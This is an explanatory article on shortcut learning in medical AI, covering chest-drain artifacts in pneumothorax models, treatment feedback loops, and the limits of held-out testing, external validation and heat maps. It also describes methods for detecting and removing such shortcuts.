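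Using one model can also make another less accurate. In a second experiment, doctors used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, and preventing the injury also prevented some deaths. When they prevented half of the injuries the model correctly predicted, a new model trained to predict death on the altered New York records had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.86 on the unaltered records. The area under its precision-recall curve fell more, from 0.23 to 0.16.

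The researchers tried removing patients whose care had changed because of a prediction, and also tried adding an input that marked those patients. Neither method fully restored the models' performance, and both require the hospital to know which predictions staff acted on. *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, from the University of Michigan, reports that Vaid wants health systems to promptly start tracking these patients.

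### Predictions that fulfill themselves

Preventing a predicted death makes a model look wrong, but a model can also look right because its prediction led doctors to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's data will never show it.

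*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a model can harm patients while its AUROC rises. In the paper's example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with advanced cancer, then restricts it to those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts longer survival for patients with slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withdraws radiotherapy from the patients it helps most.

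Suppose 60% of patients with slow-growing tumors survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumors survive with it and 25% without it. If the groups are equally large, withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors raises the AUROC of a model that predicts survival from tumor growth rate from 0.60 to 0.68. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because more patients with fast-growing tumors die.

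A falling AUROC can likewise be a good or bad sign. The table shows van Amsterdam and colleagues' results for a model that divides patients into two groups, used at a hospital that previously treated either all patients or none.

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
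| Low-risk | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

Most hospitals treat some patients and not others, so real cases will seldom fit the table exactly. But the table still shows that a change in AUROC means little unless the hospital knows which patients it treated before and which it treats now.

Treatment can also distort calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model predicts a 40% risk of septic shock and prompt treatment halves it, the observed rate will be 20%, and the model will appear to overestimate risk. In the same simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes.

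To find out whether a model helps, a hospital therefore has to compare patients' outcomes with and without it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use the model or not. Such trials can take years, and by then changes in care may have made the model outdated.

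## Why do standard tests miss these shortcuts?

A model that detects chest drains can pass all the checks that developers usually run first. Trials that compare patients' outcomes are slow, so developers start with quicker checks. They test the model on data they held back from training, report an average score, try the model at another hospital and check that no input was recorded after the time of the prediction.

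### Random splits

Developers often split a dataset at random, such as 80% for training the model and 20% for testing it. This catches a model that has only memorized its training examples. But drains are about equally common among the pneumothorax patients in both parts, so the drain detector from the 10,000-film example would also score about 0.895 on the test films. Keeping all of a patient's films in the same part prevents the model from being tested on patients it was trained on, but it doesn't change how the hospital treated them. Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times, has the same weakness because every part contains the same artifacts.

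Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, randomly shuffled the contents of each example to measure how well networks could do on data that no doctor could interpret. A shuffled X-ray has the same number of pixels of each brightness, but it no longer shows a lung. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on original data and on shuffled data.

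| Data | Original, same source | Shuffled, same source | Original, another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Testing on the held-back data did not reveal the drop in performance at another source. Some of the score on shuffled data may reflect real disease. For example, thickened heart muscle can raise the voltages in an ECG. But the networks trained on shuffled chest X-rays from the large public archives had AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.51 on shuffled X-rays from other archives, so what they had learned was largely specific to the source.

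In *Mask of truth* (2024), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues removed a rectangle containing the lungs from chest X-rays in PadChest and trained networks on what remained. On held-out X-rays with the same area removed, the networks still had AUROCs of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia.

Tests of newer models that answer written questions about images can fail in a similar way. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a small text-only model trained on a benchmark's questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading image-and-text models in the comparison.

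### Average scores

If 80% of the pneumothorax patients in a test have drains, the undrained patients carry only a fifth of the weight in the overall AUROC. If a model's AUROC stays at 0.95 on drained patients but falls from 0.90 to 0.60 on undrained ones, the overall figure falls only from 0.94 to 0.88. Performance on the smaller group is also hard to measure precisely. A test with 100 cases would include just 20 undrained ones, so missing two more of them would lower sensitivity in that group by 10 percentage points.

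Averages can also hide how a model's performance depends on what doctors already know about a patient. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays to estimate how likely each patient's X-ray was to show a given finding. For edema (fluid in the lungs), their image network had an AUROC of 0.90 in the quarter of patients with the lowest estimated risk, but 0.81 in the quarter with the highest, whose histories gave doctors the most reason to look for edema.

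Pooling different kinds of question causes a similar problem in tests of current models. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model answered 55.3% of questions about chest X-rays correctly without the images. Gemma-4-26B, which was given the images, answered 68.8% correctly. But in the part of the test where every finding asked about was present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, 4.5 percentage points higher than Gemma, because it answered "yes" to nearly every question about whether a finding was present.

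### External validation

Testing at another hospital can expose artifacts that differ between hospitals. When Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on NIH films, those trained without the lungs had AUROCs of only 0.58 for fluid and 0.52 for pneumonia. The comparison is imperfect because the NIH films were complete, and these networks had not been given films with lungs before. Networks trained on complete films scored higher, at 0.72 and 0.62, but they also did much worse than on PadChest.

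External validation can't expose a shortcut that works equally well at both hospitals. If 80% of pneumothorax patients at the second hospital also have drains, and drains are just as rare among its other patients, the drain detector will again score about 0.895. Testing at ten such hospitals would only make this misleading figure more precise. DeGrave and colleagues, whose COVID-19 networks did fail on outside data, also warn that external testing alone may be insufficient because the same shortcuts can exist in both the training and the outside data.

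Even when a model's score falls, the drop doesn't identify the cause. Rudolph and colleagues found that CheXNet detected lung nodules about as well on Munich emergency films as in its original test (AUROC 0.785 versus 0.780), and fluid around the lungs slightly better (0.897 versus 0.864). For pneumothorax, its AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.719. Without the drain labels on the other Munich films, different patients or different standards for the correct answer could have explained the drop.

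### Leakage checks

Chest drains and lactate orders both pass a leakage check because the information is available before the model makes its prediction. But the check does not show whether that information is new to staff.

To prevent leakage, Wang and colleagues used notes only from earlier admissions and kept all of a patient's notes and films in the same part of the data. A program given only these notes still predicted which later films would be labeled "pneumothorax" with an AUROC of 0.712. An image model that picks up the same history from the film, perhaps from signs of old surgery, may add little to what a doctor can read in the chart.

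To reduce the influence of history, the researchers paired each film that showed a finding with one that did not, choosing patients with nearly the same estimated risk. The image network's AUROC fell significantly for all 13 labels, including a drop from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax. A gentler correction, which reweighted the films so that history no longer predicted the label, significantly lowered the AUROC for only six labels.

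Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the network was inferring patients' histories from the films. People with a history of lung problems may have abnormal-looking films even when the finding is absent, which would make the paired films harder to classify.

### Why people overlook the artifact

Scoring a model separately on patients with and without chest drains would reveal the gap, but someone has to label the drains first. Rueckel and colleagues note that the limited labels in public datasets prevent this kind of analysis. The software used to label reports mainly extracts disease labels. MIMIC-CXR has a "support devices" label, but it doesn't separate chest drains from other hardware. Labeling drains by hand takes time, and a developer is unlikely to do it without already suspecting that drains matter.

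Radiologists are probably less likely to suspect a shortcut when it relies on something familiar. They know why a drain is there and look past it to the lung, so if the model correctly reports a pneumothorax on that film, they have little reason to wonder how it got the answer. Brandon Hill, a machine-learning scientist at Dartmouth, describes the trap as "presuming that the model 'sees' the same way we do", according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*.

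Other cues are invisible to people, so even a careful reviewer would miss them. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict patients' type of health insurance from chest X-rays with no abnormal findings. The AUROC was about 0.70 in one archive and 0.68 in another, and the patients' age, race and sex seemed unlikely to explain the result. Insurance type is closely related to income, which also affects people's health and the care they receive.

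### Knee X-rays, beer and refried beans

Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling (2024) deliberately gave networks a task that made no medical sense, which was to predict from knee X-rays whether each person avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project that had also asked participants about their diet. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that ResNet18, a small, widely used image network, achieved AUROCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

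The clues included differences between X-ray machines and between the clinics that took the images. The networks could also identify the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers tried to remove the effect of one clue, such as the manufacturer or the clinic, the networks relied on others they had not used before. Dartmouth Health describes these attempts as only marginally successful.

The networks had probably found real correlations among these participants. Diets may differ between the areas that the clinics serve, and a knee X-ray also contains clues to a person's sex and body size, which may be related to beer drinking. These correlations don't mean that eating beans changes the knee.

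The researchers knew from the label that the task was absurd, but they could not have learned this from an AUROC on held-back films. If the label had been "will need a knee replacement", the same clues might have produced a similar score that seemed medically plausible. They add that even if a network can learn such a clue, it may not use it when trained for another task.

### What an explanation map shows

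Researchers can make an explanation map, or heat map, by calculating how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Such maps have helped them find visible shortcuts, including side markers on X-rays. But *RoentMod* (2025) points out that experts have to review large numbers of maps by hand. It also cites studies in which the maps stayed nearly the same after researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers. Those maps may have shown edges in the image rather than what the model had learned.

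A heatmap can highlight a lung without showing what the model detected there. A chest drain often ends close to the edge of the collapsed lung, so a highlighted patch could mean either one. It could also reflect the brightness of the lung area, which depends partly on the X-ray machine. Many heatmaps are also coarse. Grad-CAM, a common method, typically produces a 7 × 7 grid for a network like CheXNet and enlarges it to fit the film, so each cell covers roughly 5 cm of the patient's chest.

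*Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs*, from 2026, shows how a saliency map can give false reassurance about what a network uses. The network predicted who would need a replacement of the other knee within five years. Grad-CAM placed 37.8% of its weight on the joint, which filled 25% of the image, and another method placed 55.8% there. Yet blacking out the joint lowered the AUROC only from 0.837 to 0.800. A doctor could not have learned from the maps that the network would do nearly as well without the joint. The rest of the image may contain legitimate signs, such as the shape of the bones, and removing the leftover text and markers made almost no difference.

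### Can maps reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts so they would know what the explanations should show. For example, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort the X-rays by age group. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background instead. They called a network faulty if adding the artifact to X-rays from other groups moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty group, and sound only if every artifact moved less than 10%. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

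The researchers compared heat maps on a similarity scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the faulty network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag, so a developer who already suspected the tag could use the maps to confirm it. But the maps could also lead a developer to suspect a sound network, because the maps from the network that did not rely on the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal. The maps worked poorly for the blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it.

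The team compared the two networks' maps of X-rays without the tag, to represent a developer who does not know about it. The similarity was 0.75 for one mapping method but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three. The paper concludes that the maps would not reveal the fault, although these low scores mean that the maps did differ. A stronger reason is that a developer usually has no fault-free network for comparison, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

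The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge networks that identified dog breeds. Some saw heat maps. Others saw concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a feature the user has named, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives their median willingness to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

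| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warned about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps and concept scores made unwarned people more hesitant about the faulty network, but not enough to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse than these participants did with images of dogs.

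Later work gives some support to using explanations to detect shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts effectively. However, a person might not notice a measurable difference between the explanations of sound and faulty models. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses explanation methods to find and label shortcuts in four medical tasks. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, combine maps from a whole test set and can detect reliance on cues that people cannot see. But to use their method, a developer must name the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, and have it recorded for each patient.

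Clinicians have not reliably spotted faulty models from heat maps either. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure. One deliberately biased model predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and heat maps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not help them regain it.

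A convincing written description of an X-ray also does not prove that the model used the image. The text-only model in *MIRAGE* produced the same kind of visual reasoning as models that were given the X-rays.

### Why clinical use may hide the fault

After a hospital installs a model, doctors still examine patients and find many of the cases it misses. This protects patients, but it can also make the model look successful. Suppose 100 people arrive with an undiagnosed pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and the hospital's model detects only chest drains. The model flags none of their first X-rays. Doctors find 95 of the cases anyway and insert drains in 80 of those patients. The drains appear on the follow-up X-rays, so the model flags all 80 patients.

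If the hospital later counts how many diagnosed patients had at least one alarm, it gets 80 out of 95, or 84%. If each drained patient had three follow-up films with some air still around the lung, the model would also have produced 240 correct alarms. Doctors would agree with every one, although none came before the diagnosis. The five undiagnosed patients would not appear in the hospital's count.

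To see the problem, the hospital would have to check whether the model flagged each patient's first film before treatment. Incident reports may not prompt that check, because most of the missed patients still received treatment in time.

Doctors may catch fewer of the model's mistakes if they start to trust it. The Michigan experiment showed that bad predictions can change a diagnosis, so a busy doctor who sees no alarm might decide that a faint line is only a fold of skin and report the film as normal. If the hospital later used its radiology reports to test the model, the model's failure to detect the collapsed lung would count as a correct answer.

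## How can developers and hospitals find such a shortcut?

Developers and hospitals usually need several tests to find a shortcut, because each test establishes something different. Tracing how the data were produced identifies suspected artifacts. Comparing groups of patients shows whether the model does worse when a suspected artifact is missing. To learn whether the model's output depends on the artifact, they have to change the artifact while keeping the patient's disease the same.

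### Listing the suspects

The easiest step for developers is to ask, before any training, who produced each input, why, and whether it would exist for a patient whose illness nobody has noticed. For a chest X-ray, this means asking about the side marker, the scanner, the patient's position and any tubes or wires. For a hospital record, it means asking about each order and each measurement that staff did not take.

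Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe a program called G-AUDIT that ranks such a list. It gives each attribute two scores. Utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

utility = uncertainty about the label − uncertainty that remains after learning the attribute

In the 10,000-film archive from the worked example, the uncertainty about pneumothorax is 0.47 bits. Learning whether a drain is visible reduces it to 0.18, so the drain's utility is 0.29 bits before the program adjusts for chance. The other score, detectability, measures how well a separately trained model can recover the attribute from the image or record. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, since a model cannot use an attribute it cannot detect.

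In 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, the year, height and width of the picture ranked highest, probably because they help identify the camera or clinic. A network could still recover them after the researchers resized every picture to the same dimensions. The patient's age was somewhat less useful for predicting cancer and much harder to detect. In the records of 34,386 intensive care patients, vasopressors, ventilator use and a missing temperature were all easy to detect.

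An attribute can rank high without being a harmful shortcut. Ventilator use predicts death partly because patients who need a ventilator are gravely ill, so a clinician still has to judge whether the model should use that information. G-AUDIT also examines the dataset rather than a trained model, and a model may ignore a high-ranked attribute. To estimate the worst case, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the training images and reversed its link with the label in the test images. When the mark was as useful as the top-ranked skin attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2.

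The ranking includes only attributes that someone has recorded. *Data AUDIT* (2023) reports that an earlier version of the method reliably flagged planted artifacts that were almost imperceptible, but the researchers knew which images contained them. Drenkow and colleagues write that G-AUDIT would find chest drains automatically, but it would need a drain label for every film, and most public archives don't have those labels.

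### Comparing patients with and without the artifact

In a subgroup test, someone first records whether each test image contains the suspected artifact. The developer then sets the model to the alarm threshold the hospital will use and calculates the share of cases it catches and the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, separately for images with and without the artifact. A model that relies on drains will miss more of the undrained cases and raise more false alarms for patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax.

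Software can do some of the labeling. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.977 for standard chest tubes on 2,977 films labeled by radiologists. But a detector may do worse on another archive, and wrong labels usually make the gap between drained and undrained cases look smaller than it is. Suppose a model detects 90% of drained cases and 50% of undrained ones, the two groups are equally large, and a fifth of the labels in each are wrong. The test will show 82% and 58%, a gap of 24 percentage points instead of 40. The drain labels in the MedCLIP study by Pedersen and colleagues are unreliable, which is one reason its small gap is not reassuring.

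A subgroup test can also suggest a shortcut where there is none, for example when patients without a drain have smaller collapses that are harder to see. It also misses any artifact that nobody thought to label.

### Searching for groups on which the model fails

Slice discovery starts from the model's errors instead of a named suspect. A slice here is a group of similar images. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used it to find out why pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women, even when the training data contained equal numbers of both. Their method has four steps:

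1. Take the list of numbers with which the network represents each film just before its final layer.
2. Compress each list to 128 numbers with an extra layer, trained on the same task.
3. Group films with similar numbers, keeping cases and non-cases apart.
4. Rank the groups by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true answer (0 or 1).

People then try to work out what the films in each of the best and worst groups have in common. For pneumothorax, the researchers already had drain labels for some films, and the groups differed in how many drains they contained. The paper's text reports fewer drains than average in the worst group of non-cases and more in the worst group of cases. A drain shortcut would produce the opposite, so this is probably a wording error. In a clearer follow-up test, the network gave films with drains higher probabilities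 of pneumothorax in both collections, in both sexes, and whether or not the patient had the disease.

Drains could explain the difference between the sexes because they were not equally common in men and women. In CheXpert, about half of the pneumothorax patients of each sex had a drain, but among patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. A program that detected only drains would therefore have an AUROC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. When Olesen and colleagues tested their network on a sample in which drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUROC was no longer statistically significant. This does not show that the difference had disappeared, and the groups also differed in the patients' other diseases.

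The researchers repeated the search for atelectasis, in which part of a lung fails to inflate. This time they noticed ECG wires in the films, so they labeled 100 films from each of the best and worst groups.

| Films | Wires visible in the worst group | Wires visible in the best group |
|---|---|---|
| No atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| Atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The network did badly on healthy lungs with wires and well on diseased lungs with wires, which is what would happen if wires raised its score. The wires may also indicate something else, such as a portable scanner or a patient lying in bed. The researchers, who are not radiologists, labeled the wires themselves and did not repeat the balanced test, so it is still a hypothesis that wires explain the difference between men and women.

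Every search of this kind produces a worst group, even if the model has no shortcut. The films in it may simply be blurred, wrongly labeled or hard to read. A person also has to recognize what the films share, so the method can miss scanner noise and other cues that people cannot see. If nearly every case in the test data has a drain, there may be too few failures to form a group. A hospital that has bought a closed product usually cannot run this version, which needs the network's internal numbers.

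### Covering part of the image

Masking needs only the model's scores. The tester blanks out the part of the image where the disease should be and checks whether the model still gets the answer right. The study by Sourget and colleagues did this with 93,203 films from PadChest, using outlines of the lungs drawn by software. They made five versions of every film:

- the full film
- the film with the lungs removed along their outline
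- the film with a rectangle around the lungs removed
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

They trained a separate network on each version and tested every network on all five versions. The rectangles matter because removing the lungs along their outline leaves their shape visible.

For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the network trained on full films had an AUROC of 0.91 with the whole rectangle visible, 0.86 with the lungs missing, and 0.47, about chance, with only the lungs visible. It seems not to have used the lungs, but it may have used a real sign outside their outline, because the fluid collects between the lung and the chest wall and some of it may lie there.

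To check whether the masked films still contained signs a doctor could use, the researchers showed 75 films to a radiology resident. The films with the lungs removed contained 35 instances of the five diseases in the study, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. So the networks were probably using something doctors don't normally look for, though the test had only one reader, who lacked basic information about how each film was taken.

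A masked image can mislead the tester because it looks unlike anything in the model's training data. The score of 0.47 may be partly due to the unfamiliar black surroundings. Training a separate network on each version of the images helps to check this, but doesn't show what the original network uses.

The size of a mask can also reveal the diagnosis. In a second experiment, Sourget and colleagues used photographs of the back of the eye to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look at the proportions of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and not at its size alone. A network given only the disc had an AUROC of 0.78. When the researchers slightly enlarged the cutout for only the healthy or only the ill group, the AUROC rose to 1.0. The network could evidently use the size of the cutout, and it may already have been using the size of the disc. Masking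 would not have revealed this, because the disc is the right region to use. Masking can also miss a chest drain that lies across the lung, or scanner noise within the lung.

### Editing the image

A counterfactual image alters the original less than a mask does. Researchers have made some by hand, drawing ink beside a mole or swapping the side markers of two X-rays. Image generators can now make changes that nobody could photograph, such as adding a disease to a healthy person's X-ray. *RoentMod* does this from a written instruction, combining a generator trained on chest X-rays with a general method for modifying an existing picture.

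For each patient, the test used a film that the radiologist had reported as normal and up to six edited copies, each with one finding added. The researchers gave all of these images to four existing models and checked whether adding one finding raised the scores for the others. If adding a lump in the lung also raises the score for a hernia, the model may be treating any sign of illness as a sign of hernia.

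Before this, a radiologist and a radiology resident had each assessed 400 edited films without knowing the editing instruction. They judged 93% realistic. For six findings, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of films. The researchers dropped two others, emphysema and lung nodules, because they appeared in only 76% and 70%. The readers saw no real films for comparison, so we don't know how often they would have called a genuine X-ray unrealistic.

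The researchers measured changes in the models' scores in percentiles, so a film that goes from the 20th to the 80th percentile for a disease has moved 60 points. In a model called ElixrB, adding another finding affected the pneumonia and edema scores most, raising them by 58 to 75 points. Another model, Ark+, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

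Some of these shifts are probably false alarms. The generator added an unrequested enlarged heart to 92% of the films meant to show edema and to 35% to 50% of those meant to show another disease. A model that reports an enlarged heart on such a film is right. The generator may also leave traces that people cannot see, and a model could react to those instead of the disease. To help rule this out, testers could pass the original film through the generator without adding a finding and use the result as the baseline.

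*RoentMod* adds diseases to images, so it doesn't test for drains or other devices. Sourget and colleagues mention two other methods that limit the edit to a marked area of the image. These are better suited to testing for chest drains, where the edit must remove the tube without changing the edge of the lung. Any edit can only test for an artifact that someone has already thought of.

### Locating the shortcut

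If a model does depend on an artifact, the developer may want to know where in the image it finds the clue. OSCAR, the method by Achara and colleagues, combines explanation maps from a whole test set and compares three models:

- the model under test
- a model trained for the same task on data in which the suspected attribute is unrelated to the disease
- a model trained to recognize the attribute itself

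The program divides every image into regions, ranks them by how much they influence each model, and takes each region's median rank across all images. It then removes from the other two rankings whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain, and correlates what is left. A high correlation means the tested model differs from the balanced one by relying on the regions that reveal the attribute.

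The researchers tried this on CheXpert films with a deliberately extreme training set, in which nearly all the patients with fluid around the lungs were women and nearly all the others were men. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92, and they fell toward zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. On photographs of faces, the method highlighted particular areas, such as the lower face, but on the X-rays the important regions were too widely spread for the map to single out one area.

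The study also shows that finding an attribute encoded in a network is not enough to identify a shortcut. A simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the internal numbers of the skewed X-ray model with an AUROC of 0.92, and from those of the balanced model with an AUROC of 0.91, even though using sex would have helped the balanced model far less.

OSCAR needs a label for the attribute and images that line up with one another, and it has the weaknesses of explanation maps. The balanced model may have its own shortcuts, which OSCAR would not detect. Achara and colleagues did not test OSCAR on devices. Chest drains could be difficult because they can enter on either side of the chest, and a median over many films may blur them.

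### Testing models that use patient records

With hospital records, a tester can discard everything after an event that suggests clinicians had recognized the illness, such as a test or treatment order, and measure the model again, as Kamran and colleagues did with Epic's sepsis model. The AUROC may drop even if the model doesn't use the shortcut, because the predictions are made earlier or because patients' lengths of stay differ. A fairer test compares patients at the same hour after arrival and includes only those for whom nobody has yet placed an order. This test still won't detect a model's reliance on a nurse's worry that shows up as extra measurements before the first order.

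Developers can also train a second model without orders, treatments or the timing of tests. If it does as well as the original on patients whom staff don't yet suspect of having the condition, the hospital can use it instead. But equal scores don't prove that the original ignores orders, since two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. A lower score is also ambiguous, because removing a lactate test removes both its result and the evidence that a doctor was suspicious. The developer should therefore also try keeping the results of routine tests while removing the orders that depend on suspicion.

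The third approach is to alter the vital signs in a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk changes. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues did this with models that predict death in the hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care data. They took the records of five patients who had survived with healthy readings and varied one vital sign at a time across its whole observed range. In other cases they changed several at once.

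They also made 12 cases of gradual deterioration, using a program that repeatedly changed a healthy patient's readings in whatever direction most increased the model's error. Two doctors reviewed all 12 and agreed that the risk of death was high.

The table shows how many of the dangerous cases each of three models recognized. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a series of readings in order, and the channel-wise version first processes each vital sign separately.

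| Model | One vital sign abnormal | Several abnormal | Gradual deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

The paper reports that the models missed 66% of the test cases. Logistic regression responded to only one end of each vital sign's range, such as very fast breathing but not very slow breathing. When six vital signs were all dangerously high, its predicted risk fell. A transformer, a newer kind of network, responded to both high and low systolic blood pressure but still missed very slow breathing and high fever. Giving deaths more weight in training made little difference.

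These results are worrying, but the percentages depend heavily on how the researchers defined a correct answer. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases. For the rest, the researchers treated death as the correct prediction whenever a patient's readings stayed in a dangerous range. Many real patients with a high fever survive, particularly if everything else is normal. Some of the invented records may also be biologically implausible, and the cases with several abnormal readings were much further from the training data than ordinary test patients. A low score could even be an accurate estimate of risk under usual care, if staff normally treat that problem well.

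A weak response also doesn't show what the model is using instead. A model can respond correctly to vital signs and still rely on orders, and changing the vital signs would not reveal this. A tester can check for it by adding or deleting an order while keeping the vital signs fixed. Some of the models' inputs also showed whether staff had measured a value or the software had filled it in, and changing the values doesn't test whether a model relies on that information.

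### How common are device shortcuts?

Many visible devices cause no problem, although the well-known case of the chest drain may give the impression that they all do. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for device shortcuts in six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. It examined 1,347 candidates in which an implant, tube, coil or other trace of treatment might give away the answer. It confirmed 9 shortcuts and classed 48 as borderline. In the other 1,290, the device was harmless or part of what the question was meant to test.

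That is 0.7% of the candidates, whereas about 80% of the pneumothorax films in the original NIH test set showed a drain. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the first counts questions whose answer is revealed by a device and the second counts patients who have a device. But they suggest that a developer can't infer the risk in one dataset from the risk in another. Exam questions often mention the treatment in the text or ask about the device itself, while a hospital archive accumulates films of treated patients.

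A language model made most of these judgments, and the researchers did not test whether other models used the nine confirmed shortcuts. Deleting an implant could change the medical content of the image, so they recommend leaving such questions out. They edited 200 other images to remove arrows, circles and similar hints, which lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini by 3.55 percentage points but that of the larger GPT-5.4 by only 0.05. The effect of the same visible hints can therefore vary widely between models.

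### What reporting guidelines require

Reporting guidelines call for some of the information that these tests need, but they don't require the tests themselves. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024 for studies of clinical prediction models, covers how and when researchers measured each input, what treatments the patients received, where relevant, and how the researchers handled those treatments in the analysis. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging updated in 2024, calls for an analysis of the cases the model got wrong.

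TRIPOD+AI also recommends reporting results for key subgroups, but its example is sociodemographic groups. A study could therefore report results for men and women without separating patients with and without a drain. For the CheXpert model that Olesen and colleagues tested, such a report would have shown a difference between the sexes but not the drains that probably caused much of it.

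## Can the shortcut be removed without losing useful information?

Developers can often remove a shortcut without losing useful information if they know what it is and have enough patients who don't fit the pattern, such as people with an untreated pneumothorax. They can change the training data, the way the network learns or the scores it produces. Most remedies discard some information, and whether it was useful depends on which patients the model will assess.

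### Changing the training images

Cropping works when the artifact lies outside the diseased area, as with surgical ink beside a mole. A chest drain is harder to crop out because it often lies across the lung.

Developers can also leave out the treated patients. In the 10,000-film archive from the worked example, this would remove 800 of the 1,000 pneumothorax cases. The remaining 200 are the kind the emergency department needs to find, but they may be too few to train a network to recognize the thin line that marks a pneumothorax. The network would also be trained without any films showing drains, so its output for patients with drains would be unpredictable.

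Rueckel and colleagues kept patients with chest drains in the data. Medical students and radiologists traced the pneumothorax itself, the gap between the collapsed lung and the chest wall, and expert radiologists checked the outlines. One part of the network learned to outline this gap, and another part then classified whether the X-ray showed a pneumothorax. Recognizing a drain does little to help outline the gap, so the network had to learn something about the lung.

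The final network's AUROC was 0.06 higher for patients with a drain than for those without, down from a gap of 0.17 for an earlier version. For collapses wider than 1 cm, the drain no longer made a statistically significant difference. Some bias remained for smaller ones, possibly because the team could not outline the smallest collapses and left them out of the training data.

The outlines may not account for all of the improvement. The earlier version had outlines for 47% of its positive films, yet its overall AUROC was 0.726, while networks trained without outlines reached up to 0.778 on the same test films. The final version was also trained on films from more hospitals and used no positive labels extracted by software.

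Outlining takes a lot of expert time, but unlike most other remedies, it doesn't require anyone to identify the artifact first. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that it could also reduce reliance on unnoticed shortcuts, though they tested only drains.
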